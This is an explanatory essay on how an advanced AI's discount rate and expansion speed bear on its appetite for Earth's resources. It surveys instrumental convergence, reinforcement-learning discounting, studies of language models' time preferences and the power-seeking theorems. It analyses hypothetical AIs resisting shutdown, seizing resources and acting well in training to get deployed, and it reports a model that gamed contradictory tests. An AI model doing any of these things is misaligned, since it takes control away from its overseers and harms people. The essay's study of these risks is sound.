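# How discount rates and expansion speed affect an advanced agent's demand for nearby resources

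## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some goal, such as a person, a firm or an artificial intelligence. Its discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down the value of things that come later. An agent with a high rate cares mostly about the next few years, while one with a rate of zero gives the year one million the same weight as tomorrow. Economists use discount rates to work out how much a society should save and how fast a mine owner should dig. Discount rates also bear on whether an AI far more capable than people, if it wanted matter and energy, would start with the nearest supply, which includes the Earth, or go elsewhere.

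People who have considered this disagree. The physicist Frank Tipler, writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), argued that AIs will leave Earth "and never look back". Humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so Tipler saw no reason for the two to fight. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued similarly, in a keynote reported by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, that most resources lie in space rather than in the biosphere, and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The economics writer Noah Smith bases a policy on a similar idea, proposing in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) to speed up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less over scarce resources.

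Fast thinking doesn't by itself make nearby atoms worth more to a machine than distant ones. It means more steps of thought per year of waiting, but the wait counts against a distant star only if the machine's goals give less weight to later results, or if it loses something else by waiting. The opposing view is that the Earth's atoms are worth far more to a machine that thinks much faster than a person, because they are already at hand and the machine could do an enormous amount of work during a voyage of decades to another star. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

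Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: which matter the agent takes first, whether it leaves any matter alone permanently, and whether it uses what it takes immediately or stores it. An agent could go to the asteroids first and come back for the Earth fifty years later. Tipler would then have been right about the order but wrong about whether the Earth is spared, which is what matters to people living here. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that richer supplies elsewhere do not by themselves give an agent a reason to leave nearby ones alone.

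The question about storage requires distinguishing between taking a resource, which means gaining control of it, and using it, which means spending it irreversibly. Someone might buy a coal seam in one decade and burn the coal in another. An agent that seized the Earth and then dismantled nothing for a million years would leave a very different planet from one that began dismantling the crust the same week.

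Nearby resources are the matter and energy that an agent can use soon and with little effort: the Earth, the rest of the solar system and the Sun's output. By this definition, Schmidhuber's example does not really support the idea that an agent would leave the solar system. The sunlight that misses the Earth is a nearby resource, only minutes away at the speed of light, and an agent could abandon the biosphere for it without going near another star.

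### What a discount rate does to the future

Call the discount rate δ. Something that would be worth V if it came now is worth V × e^(−δt) if it comes in t years, where e is about 2.718. The share of the original value that survives depends very heavily on the rate:

| Discount rate | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 50% | 0.09% | about 1 part in 10^304 |
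| 1% a year | 90% | 37% | about 4 parts in 10^44 |
| 0.001% a year | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Over ten years, the present values given by the three rates differ by a factor of two at most. Over ten thousand years, they differ enormously. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Suppose, impossibly, that an agent could have all of them in 10,000 years, and that it values each atom equally. At a discount rate of 7% a year, they are worth less to it than a single atom today. At 1%, they are worth far less than the Earth today, which has about 10^50 atoms. At 0.001%, they lose only about a tenth of their value to the delay, and the Earth's value is negligible by comparison.

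A patient agent is one whose discount rate is zero or close to zero. How close it has to be depends on the length of the wait. An agent with a rate of 1% is patient enough for a trip to the asteroid belt but far too impatient for a trip across the galaxy.

Why would an agent value the present more at all? There are three reasons, and they do not have the same consequences.

Pure time preference means caring less about a good only because it comes later. Many economists regard a 1928 paper on saving by the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey as the origin of modern discounting. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote Ramsey's verdict that the practice is "ethically indefensible", but they also show that he was less stern elsewhere. He wrote of the distant time when the world cools and everything dies that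 "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek defend a pure time preference for human wellbeing, on grounds such as special duties to people close to us. Those grounds have no obvious counterpart in a machine built to make paperclips, but a machine could act on a time preference without having good grounds for it.

The hazard rate is the yearly chance that something ends the agent or its plans. If that chance is a steady h, the probability that the agent is still there to enjoy a good after t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying the good's value by that probability has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. This is the least controversial reason to discount. Beard and Kaczmarek report that the economist Nicholas Stern, in a well-known analysis of climate policy, rejected every other ground for pure discounting but still discounted by 0.1% a year for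 the background risk of human extinction. Even that rate leaves only 37% of the value after a thousand years. Beard and Kaczmarek add that the rate should cover only the risk that does not depend on the choice at hand, which is important for an AI. If part of an agent's hazard comes from people who might switch it off, the agent can lower its hazard rate by acting against them, and the calculation has to count that as a benefit of the action.

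The return from investing now makes early resources more productive, rather than making later results count for less. If an agent can build factories that build more factories, and its capacity grows at 7% a year, a tonne of steel today is worth about two tonnes in ten years. An agent with no time preference and no fear of being destroyed may therefore still be in a great hurry to get its first materials, so haste is weak evidence of impatience.

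What such an agent does with its materials is another matter. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a saver who does not mind when the enjoyment comes and whose unspent resources keep growing. This person always does better by waiting another year, so puts off consumption indefinitely and, like a miser, grows fabulously rich while living in poverty. Ramsey's way out was that extra consumption brings less and less benefit as people get richer, which makes it sensible to enjoy some of the wealth early, while they are still relatively poor. Economists put this into a rule for discounting future consumption:

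consumption discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth of consumption

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. For an agent that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first, η is zero, and so is the second term. Growth then gives the agent no reason to spend early, and the miser's problem returns in full. Pure time preference and hazard give an agent reason to take resources early and use them early, whereas a good return on investment gives it reason to take them early and use them late.

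### Why many goals lead to resource-seeking

This question matters mainly if most AIs would want resources. The reason to think they would is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining any of several instrumental values (things worth having for the sake of something else) would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". They include self-preservation, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

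In a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will seek resources. A page introducing the paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), describes "drives", which are tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The running example in Omohundro's March 2008 talk, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). More of each helps with almost any goal, including chess, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do something that helps with many of their aims, such as filing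 a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation combines the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals with the claim that agents with those goals will pursue them. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. Thorstad adds that even if agents do pursue power, the thesis does not specify how much of it they will seek. Bostrom's thesis is that resources are useful to have, and Omohundro's 2008 argument gives the reasons, but neither specifies how soon an agent will want them or from where.

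In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly because they can then use them for longer and can keep others from getting there first. He also noted that most resources are ultimately in space. But neither the talk nor the essay mentions a discount rate, and the point about longer use holds only for some resources. A computer acquired ten years earlier gives ten more years of computing, and sunlight that nobody collects is lost. A tonne of hydrogen fuel, however, yields the same energy whenever its owner burns it, so a patient agent with no rivals gains nothing from acquiring the fuel early unless it can invest the energy or would otherwise lose the fuel.

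Bostrom went further and considered discounting directly. The paper predicts that self-copying probes would build a sphere of infrastructure that spreads out from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. Starting this expansion requires only one successful probe, which takes so few resources that expanding could be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about its home planet, since it could use the extra matter for computers and defences. A footnote discusses the objection that further expansion must eventually stop being worthwhile, because the speed of light limits an agent's territory to growing as some power of time, while exponential discounting shrinks value faster than any power of time can raise it.

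Bostrom's answer is no, because discounting shrinks the costs as well. Say that a probe costs C, eventually brings in resources worth B, and takes τ years from launch to payoff. Seen from today, a launch T years from now costs C × e^(−δT) and brings in B × e^(−δ(T+τ)). The date T cancels out of the comparison, and the launch pays whenever

B × e^(−δτ) > C.

This seems right, but it leaves out the effect of the agent's patience, which enters through the term e^(−δτ) that Bostrom sets aside as "a constant factor". With a delay of 100 years between launch and payoff, a probe has to return about 2.7 times the resources used to launch it at a discount rate of 1%, and about 1,100 times at 7%. A machine that copies itself across a whole star system might well manage either. With a delay of 10,000 years, the required return at 1% is about 10^43 times the resources used, which no star system offers.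 So a high enough discount rate can prevent an expansion from ever starting, but discounting does not halt one later if the delay stays the same for each new probe. The delay does grow if the agent needs everything shipped home, because the trip gets longer as the frontier recedes. Bostrom concedes something similar in another footnote, which lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an agent might not bother to develop a technology.

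Three fields help answer how patient an advanced AI would be and how that patience would affect its behavior. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, uses a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies reward once for each further time step, though a trained system need not end up with a matching discount rate of its own. The economics of extraction covers how owners of mines and oil wells decide which deposit to open first and how fast to empty it when the proceeds could be earning interest. Estimates of expansion through space cover how fast an agent's industry could grow, how fast the edge of its territory could move, and how much of the reachable universe (the region that probes launched now could ever reach) becomes unreachable with each year of delay as space expands. That loss gives even an agent that discounts nothing a reason to launch its probes early, and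 the first ones would have to be built from nearby material.

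## Where an artificial agent's discount rate comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts itself to collect more. Its designers have to decide how to add up rewards that arrive at different times. Most of them use the discounted return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines, for an agent at step t, as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

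Here R is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 35% as much if it comes ten steps later.

An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). This number is called the agent's effective horizon, because the agent values the endless stream as much as 1/(1−γ) steps of undiscounted reward with nothing after them. At γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, though a reward 1,000 steps away still keeps 37% of its value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the total discount weight. If that share is 1%, the horizon at γ = 0.999 is about 4,600 steps.

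A steady hazard acts like a discount rate, so γ can also represent the risk that something permanently ends the agent, with a chance of 1 − γ at every step. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the effective horizon then matches the agent's expected lifetime. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give engine failure and someone shutting down a robot as examples. They warn that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the agent's actions, as it does for an agent that can stop people from switching it off.

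### From steps to years

A step in reinforcement learning has no fixed length. To compare an agent's patience with an interest rate or the length of a space voyage, one has to convert γ to calendar time. If the agent takes n steps a year, then t years contain nt steps, and setting γ^(nt) equal to e^(−δt) gives

δ = −n ln γ.

The table applies this to γ = 0.999.

| Length of a step | Effective horizon | Discount rate δ |
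|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | about 31,600 per year |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 8.8 per year |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 0.37 per year (37%) |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 0.001 per year (0.1%) |

A value of γ therefore does not measure patience in years unless the length of a step is known. Long horizons with short steps also require a γ extremely close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process that a controller adjusts hourly and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching γ is about 0.999998, equivalent to a discount rate of 1.8% a year. An agent with one-second steps would need a γ of about 0.9999999997 to discount at 1% a year.

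### The training discount and the learned preference

Designers often choose γ for mathematical and computational convenience rather than to reflect how much anyone cares about the future. In an endless task, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity, and plans with infinite totals can't be ranked by those totals. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the total is finite and the standard methods of calculating it converge. A lower γ also saves computing time, because each round of the calculation leaves at most γ times the previous error. Cutting the error tenfold takes up to 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and up to about 2,300 at γ = 0.999.

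A low γ can also compensate for poor information. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews work suggesting that an agent may do better by planning with a lower γ when it has little data or its estimates are rough, though a low γ does harm in other settings. If an agent's guesses about the distant future are mostly error, it loses little by ignoring them. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when it serves purposes like these and isn't part of the task description.

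Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text, and many then go through reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all software frameworks for this training set γ to 1, so that rewards are not discounted. In many of these setups, the model writes its whole response as a series of pieces of text called tokens, and gets a single reward at the end if the answer is correct. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that discounting suits this setup badly because it would shrink the only signal the training depends on. At γ = 0.999 per token, the reward for a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would be about 1/22,000 of the reward for a correct answer given immediately.

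Training with γ = 1 gives equal weight to every step up to the end of the task and no weight to anything afterwards. If the task takes ten minutes, the training contains no information about how the model should value next year, so using γ = 1 does not show that these models are patient agents.

Some teams have deliberately set γ below 1 to make models quicker. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". The model used fewer turns when γ was lower, approaching the five or six that the best strategy needs. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four models with and without discounting. The discounted ones wrote shorter answers and were about as accurate on average, although discounting too heavily favoured short answers over correct ones. In *ProCredit* (2026), discounting also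 led to fewer turns, but the models lost accuracy on medium and hard tasks. These results show that the training discount affects behaviour, but the models learned to save tokens and turns, and a turn could last a second or a week. None of the experiments tested whether a model prefers rewards this year to rewards next year.

γ is a setting of the training algorithm. It influences which behaviours training strengthens, but the trained system need not contain a copy of it. In some designs, γ is built into the agent's decisions. An agent trained by Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted return of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A language model has no such step. One model might care only about finishing its current task, while another wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a thousand years and behaves well in training because good behaviour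 gets it deployed. The two could earn identical rewards at any γ, in which case training would not favour either of them.

### Average reward and hyperbolic discounting

Designers can also avoid discounting altogether. Dewanto and Gallagher discuss agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which has advantages when the task itself gives no reason to discount. Such an agent is extremely patient. Suppose it can start making one paperclip an hour either today or in a million years, and will continue for ever in both cases. The long-run average is the same, so the agent is indifferent between the two and has no reason to hurry towards any resource.

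A stricter standard, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, requires a plan to be at least as good as any other at every γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. This breaks the tie in favour of starting today, because an earlier start is worth more at any γ below 1. So two agents that most people would call infinitely patient can differ on whether to take the nearest matter now. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a plan meeting Blackwell's standard always exists in problems with finitely many states and actions. In such problems, once γ is above the critical value, making the agent more patient gives it no reason to change its plan.

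People and animals seem to discount in yet another way. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward t years away by

1/(1 + kt),

where k sets the steepness. The yearly discount rate starts at k and falls as the delay grows. This makes an enormous difference for distant resources. With k at 1% a year, something 10,000 years away keeps about 1% of its value, against 4 parts in 10^44 under exponential discounting at the same rate. An agent could therefore be as impatient as an ordinary investor about next year and still care a good deal about another part of the galaxy.

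Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent reverse its plans. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the smaller sum, but would choose to wait if the options were 365 and 366 days away. Similarly, suppose an agent would gain 1 unit by dismantling a planet on some future date, or 2 units by leaving it alone for another 50 years. If k is 10% a year, then a thousand years before that date the agent values the early option at 0.0099 and the late one at 0.0189, so it plans to leave the planet alone. When the date arrives, the early option is worth 1 and the late one 0.33, so it dismantles the planet.

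An exponential discounter would compare 1 with 2 × e^(−50δ) whenever it considered the question, so it would reach the same answer each time. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting has this consistency, if the discount depends only on how far away the reward is. A hyperbolic agent's sincere intention to spare the Earth would therefore be weak evidence of what it would later do. If it foresaw that it would change its mind, it would have reason to bind itself in advance, for example by building machines to guard the planet until the later date.

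Hyperbolic discounting can be rational for an agent that is unsure of its hazard rate. Fedus and colleagues recount a derivation by Peter Sozou (1998) in which the agent's beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Its expected chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbolic curve. The curve has this shape because an agent that survives for long has probably been living in a safe world all along. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a wider family of curves by allowing other beliefs about the hazard rate.

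An agent that reasons in this way and learns from its own survival would not reverse its plan for the planet. It first estimates that its hazard rate averages 10% a year. After a thousand years without disaster, its estimate has fallen to about 0.1%, and waiting another 50 years still looks worthwhile. The agent would reverse its plan only if it restarted the original discount curve at each new moment.

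### Does fast thinking make an agent impatient?

Suppose an agent discounts by 1% for every year it experiences, and thinks a million times faster than a human. Its effective horizon is 100 subjective years, which pass in about 53 minutes of calendar time. A radio signal from Earth takes about that long to reach Jupiter at its farthest. If advanced AIs were like this, the nearest atoms would be worth vastly more to them than any others.

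Such an agent is less obviously a threat to the Earth. Its discount rate is 10,000 per calendar year, so it values a result a week away at about 1 part in 10^83 of the same result now. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. An agent this impatient would use whatever it could reach within a few hours and would have no interest in planet-scale projects, which take time to prepare.

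The main objection is that an agent need not discount by subjective time. If its goal is for paperclips to exist, it has no reason to care how many thoughts it has before they do. Thinking faster also doesn't make most hazards, such as asteroid strikes, more likely in a given year. The idea that a fast mind must be impatient probably comes from humans finding waiting tedious, but a machine could pause or run slowly during a long voyage. It seems more natural to expect an agent's discount rate to depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict.

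Speed could still matter in two ways. Designers might build an agent that discounts by a fixed γ per decision. Then n in δ = −n ln γ rises with the agent's speed, and running it a million times faster makes it a million times less patient in calendar time. Or the hazard might come from thinking itself, if each step of computation carried a small chance of corrupting the agent's goals. Such an agent could make itself more patient by thinking less while it waited.

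### What language models choose when asked

Since training settings reveal so little, researchers have tried asking the models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 immediately and various multiples of it after delays of one to sixty months. For each delay, the multiple at which a model switches to waiting shows how much it discounts later money. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. They took this to imply that larger models place considerable weight on future value. That conclusion seems too strong, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine its steepness, and a hyperbolic curve with a large discount parameter k would leave little value after even one year.

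Estimates of how steeply language models discount vary widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end of the range. Some had discount factors above 1, meaning they valued money more if it arrived later.

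*EconEvals* (2025) probably has the most careful design. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. The interest rate that best fitted a model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models tended to choose more consistently. Varying the user's name among 36 options made almost no difference in the six models tested.

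These rates look much like investment returns, which makes sense because a user who takes the $100 today can invest it. A model with no time preference would therefore give similar answers if it were trying to give sound financial advice. The design measures how models think people should handle money, which may have nothing to do with how a model would weigh outcomes it wanted for itself.

Other researchers have used the Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later that psychologists developed for people. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave it to seven recent models, 30 times each in every condition. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave it to small models from the Qwen3 family. Both describe the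 models as patient, and by human standards they are. But the questionnaire expresses k per day, and the figures look different as yearly rates:

| Who answered | k per day | Starting rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, medians (Ozer and Nti) | 0.0003 to 0.006 | 11% to 220% |
| Qwen3 models (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | below 0.005 | below 180% |
| Human comparison group (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | about 0.013 | about 475% |

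The Kirby questionnaire also cannot measure very low discount rates. The question that requires the most patience offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, so the lowest k it can register is about 0.00016, or 6% a year. A model that would wait a million years gets the same score as one that discounts at 5% a year. The questionnaire can show that a model is less impatient than a person, but not that it is patient over the timescales of journeys between stars.

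The answers also depend heavily on what came earlier in the conversation. When Ozer and Nti told models in a fresh conversation that they were under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold. When the same sentence followed a first round of answers, k rose 12.6-fold. Ozer and Nti think the models read the repeated question as a request to answer differently, which seems right. In a pilot, the Qwen model chose to wait on all 27 items, explaining that an AI has no urgent need for money and doesn't itself care about timing. After it was told it was under pressure, it took the immediate money on 21 of them.

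Even a plain instruction to favor the future or the present doesn't always change a model's choices as intended. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offering them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented.

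Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted one small model's preference between short-term and long-term options by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. This raised the odds of it choosing the long-term option by a factor of about 3.4. The model seems to represent something like a time preference, and that preference can be changed.

Some models may not have a discount rate at all. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the size of the reward for waiting, and most models' choices showed no regular relation to these variables. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a deadline of one to five years and asked them to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which would arrive too late. Their main model, a small Qwen3, chose the later sum about half the time, mostly because of its position in the list. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro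 and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so this kind of incoherence may mainly affect weaker models.

### From answers to actions

Even a coherent answer might not predict how a model acts. Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. But when they gave it programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass every test, it cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. The study didn't test patience, but it's hard to see why a model's statements about waiting for money would be more reliable than its statements about honesty.

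Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the rankings were highly consistent. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Similarly, a model that says it would rather have something in 2030 than in 2040 may not act on that preference.

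A better approach is to infer an agent's discount factor from what it does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences inferred from standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play, but models of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. The method estimates the discount factor together with other possible causes of short-sighted play, such as a failure to plan beyond the next move. An agent that cannot plan ahead acts much like one that doesn't care about the future, so a weak system might look impatient and then become more far-sighted as its planning improved, without any change in its goals.

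The remaining difficulty is the time scale. *EconEvals* estimates GPT-5's implied interest rate at 4.9% a year, based on delays of up to five years. A reward five years away would keep 78% of its value under exponential discounting and 80% under hyperbolic discounting with the same starting rate, a gap that an experimenter would struggle to detect. At 10,000 years, the reward would keep about 1 part in 10^213 of its value under exponential discounting and about 0.2% under hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter would therefore have no use for the rest of the galaxy, while a hyperbolic one might start building probes now.

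## What the power-seeking theorems say at different discount rates

Nobody knows how patient future AIs will be, so it would help to know what share of their possible goals leads to resource-seeking at each discount factor γ. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized this claim with theorems that let γ take any value from 0 to 1.

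The power-seeking theorems model an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent collects the reward of its current state and chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest possible discounted return. The theorems are about optimal policies, so they describe an agent that makes no mistakes, though Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends some of them to nearly optimal agents.

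### Power as a range of options

In the running example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Going right leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay permanently in either. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If it prefers the other, it can visit that state at most every second step.

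Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they give every state a random reward, work out the best return the agent could get, and average over all the rewards it might have faced:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the optimal return from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

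Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. Either state in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can settle has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. It falls because the agent can't settle in the other state, which matters only if the agent cares about more than its next step.

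Because there are infinitely many possible reward functions, "most" of them needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say going right "tends" to be better than going left if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour right as favour left. Every shuffle counts equally, however strange the resulting goal, so this is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to have a particular goal.

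### From γ = 0 to γ = 1

At γ = 0, the agent goes to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, left, right and shutdown each have a one in three chance of being best, however many options lie beyond them. As γ approaches 1, with rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the chances become 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for shutdown. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from the agent's patience, but it is modest in a world this small.

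When some actions have uncertain results, one action can have an advantage over others even at γ = 0. Turner gives an example with three states, A, B and C. One action leads to A, another to B, and the last to B or C with equal probability. With uniformly distributed rewards, going to A is best 42% of the time. This happens because a gamble between two states is rarely as good as the better of them, and it has nothing to do with power.

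Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate γ. It compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If everything the agent could do after the first action has a counterpart among the things it could do after the second, the second tends to be optimal and tends to give the agent at least as much POWER. Right tends to beat left because everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right.

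The counterparts must also match in timing. Suppose an agent can enter a dead end immediately, or enter a passage that leads one step later to a choice of two final rooms. Of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 100, 99, 50 and 0 to these four places, the dead end is optimal in 14 at γ = 0.1 and in only 8 at γ = 0.999. Having more options helps the patient agent, but they come a step too late to make the passage the better choice in most cases for the impatient one.

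Turner analyses this layout with random rewards. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the passage is optimal is (3 + γ)/6, which rises from 50% to 67% as γ goes from 0 to 1. The calculation also works for a longer passage. The dead end loses if its reward is lower than the discounted average of the rewards on the other route. Because the dead end's reward is uniform, the chance of this equals the expected value of that average. For a passage of k steps with independent rewards, the chance that it is optimal comes to

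1/2 + γ^k/6.

| Steps before the choice | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 56% |

The attraction of the extra options shrinks by a factor of γ with each step of distance. If the passage led to a thousand final rooms instead of two, the highest possible chance would rise from 67% to 99.9%, but distance would have the same effect. An agent therefore has to be patient for distant options to influence it, though nearby ones influence nearly every agent.

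At γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward, so it cares only about where it ends up. Theorem 6.13 therefore compares sets of final destinations, regardless of how long they take to reach. The agent tends to end up in the larger set. If it can choose between several states that it could stay in for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them, such as shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, while other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

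The results are less clear when γ is slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that gives the agent strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave a similar result about which actions are optimal to future work. A proposition in Turner's thesis partly addresses this by equating the probabilities of average optimality and Blackwell optimality for almost all reward functions. But the critical γ above which a Blackwell-optimal policy is best can be extremely close to 1 if good destinations are far away. For an agent that takes one step a day, a reward 50 years away keeps half its value only if γ is at least 0.99996.

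These theorems are about options and shutdown, not resources. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from them to conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This conjecture is the statement that matters most for the Earth.

In Turner's thesis, instrumental convergence exists at a state if two actions there have different chances of being optimal. Turner conjectures that if it exists at any γ, it exists at almost every γ, and that the ranking of plans by their chance of being optimal stops changing as γ approaches 1. Turner also conjectures that instrumental convergence can exist in a world without chance events only if, for some goals, the best plan depends on γ, and so on how patient the agent is. Turner proved a version of this last conjecture for cases in which every available plan is the single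 best one for some goal.

### When more power isn't worth having

Optimal agents don't always seek power, even at γ = 1. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north or northeast. From the north it can reach three final states, and from the northeast only two of those three. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the northern position has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern one 2/3. Yet going northeast is optimal two times out of three, because the agent's favourite state is usually one it can reach from there without the detour north.

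The appendix case involves an agent that already knows what it wants and can get it directly. Resources differ from options in that they often let an agent get more of the same thing. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step. It can stop earning for k steps, perhaps to build a mine, and then earn m units per step for ever. Carrying on as before is worth 1/(1 − γ), while the detour is worth γ^k × m/(1 − γ). The detour pays when

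γ > m^(−1/k).

The table shows how large γ has to be.

| Earnings afterwards (m) | 1-step detour | 10 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.99993 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.955 | 0.9995 |
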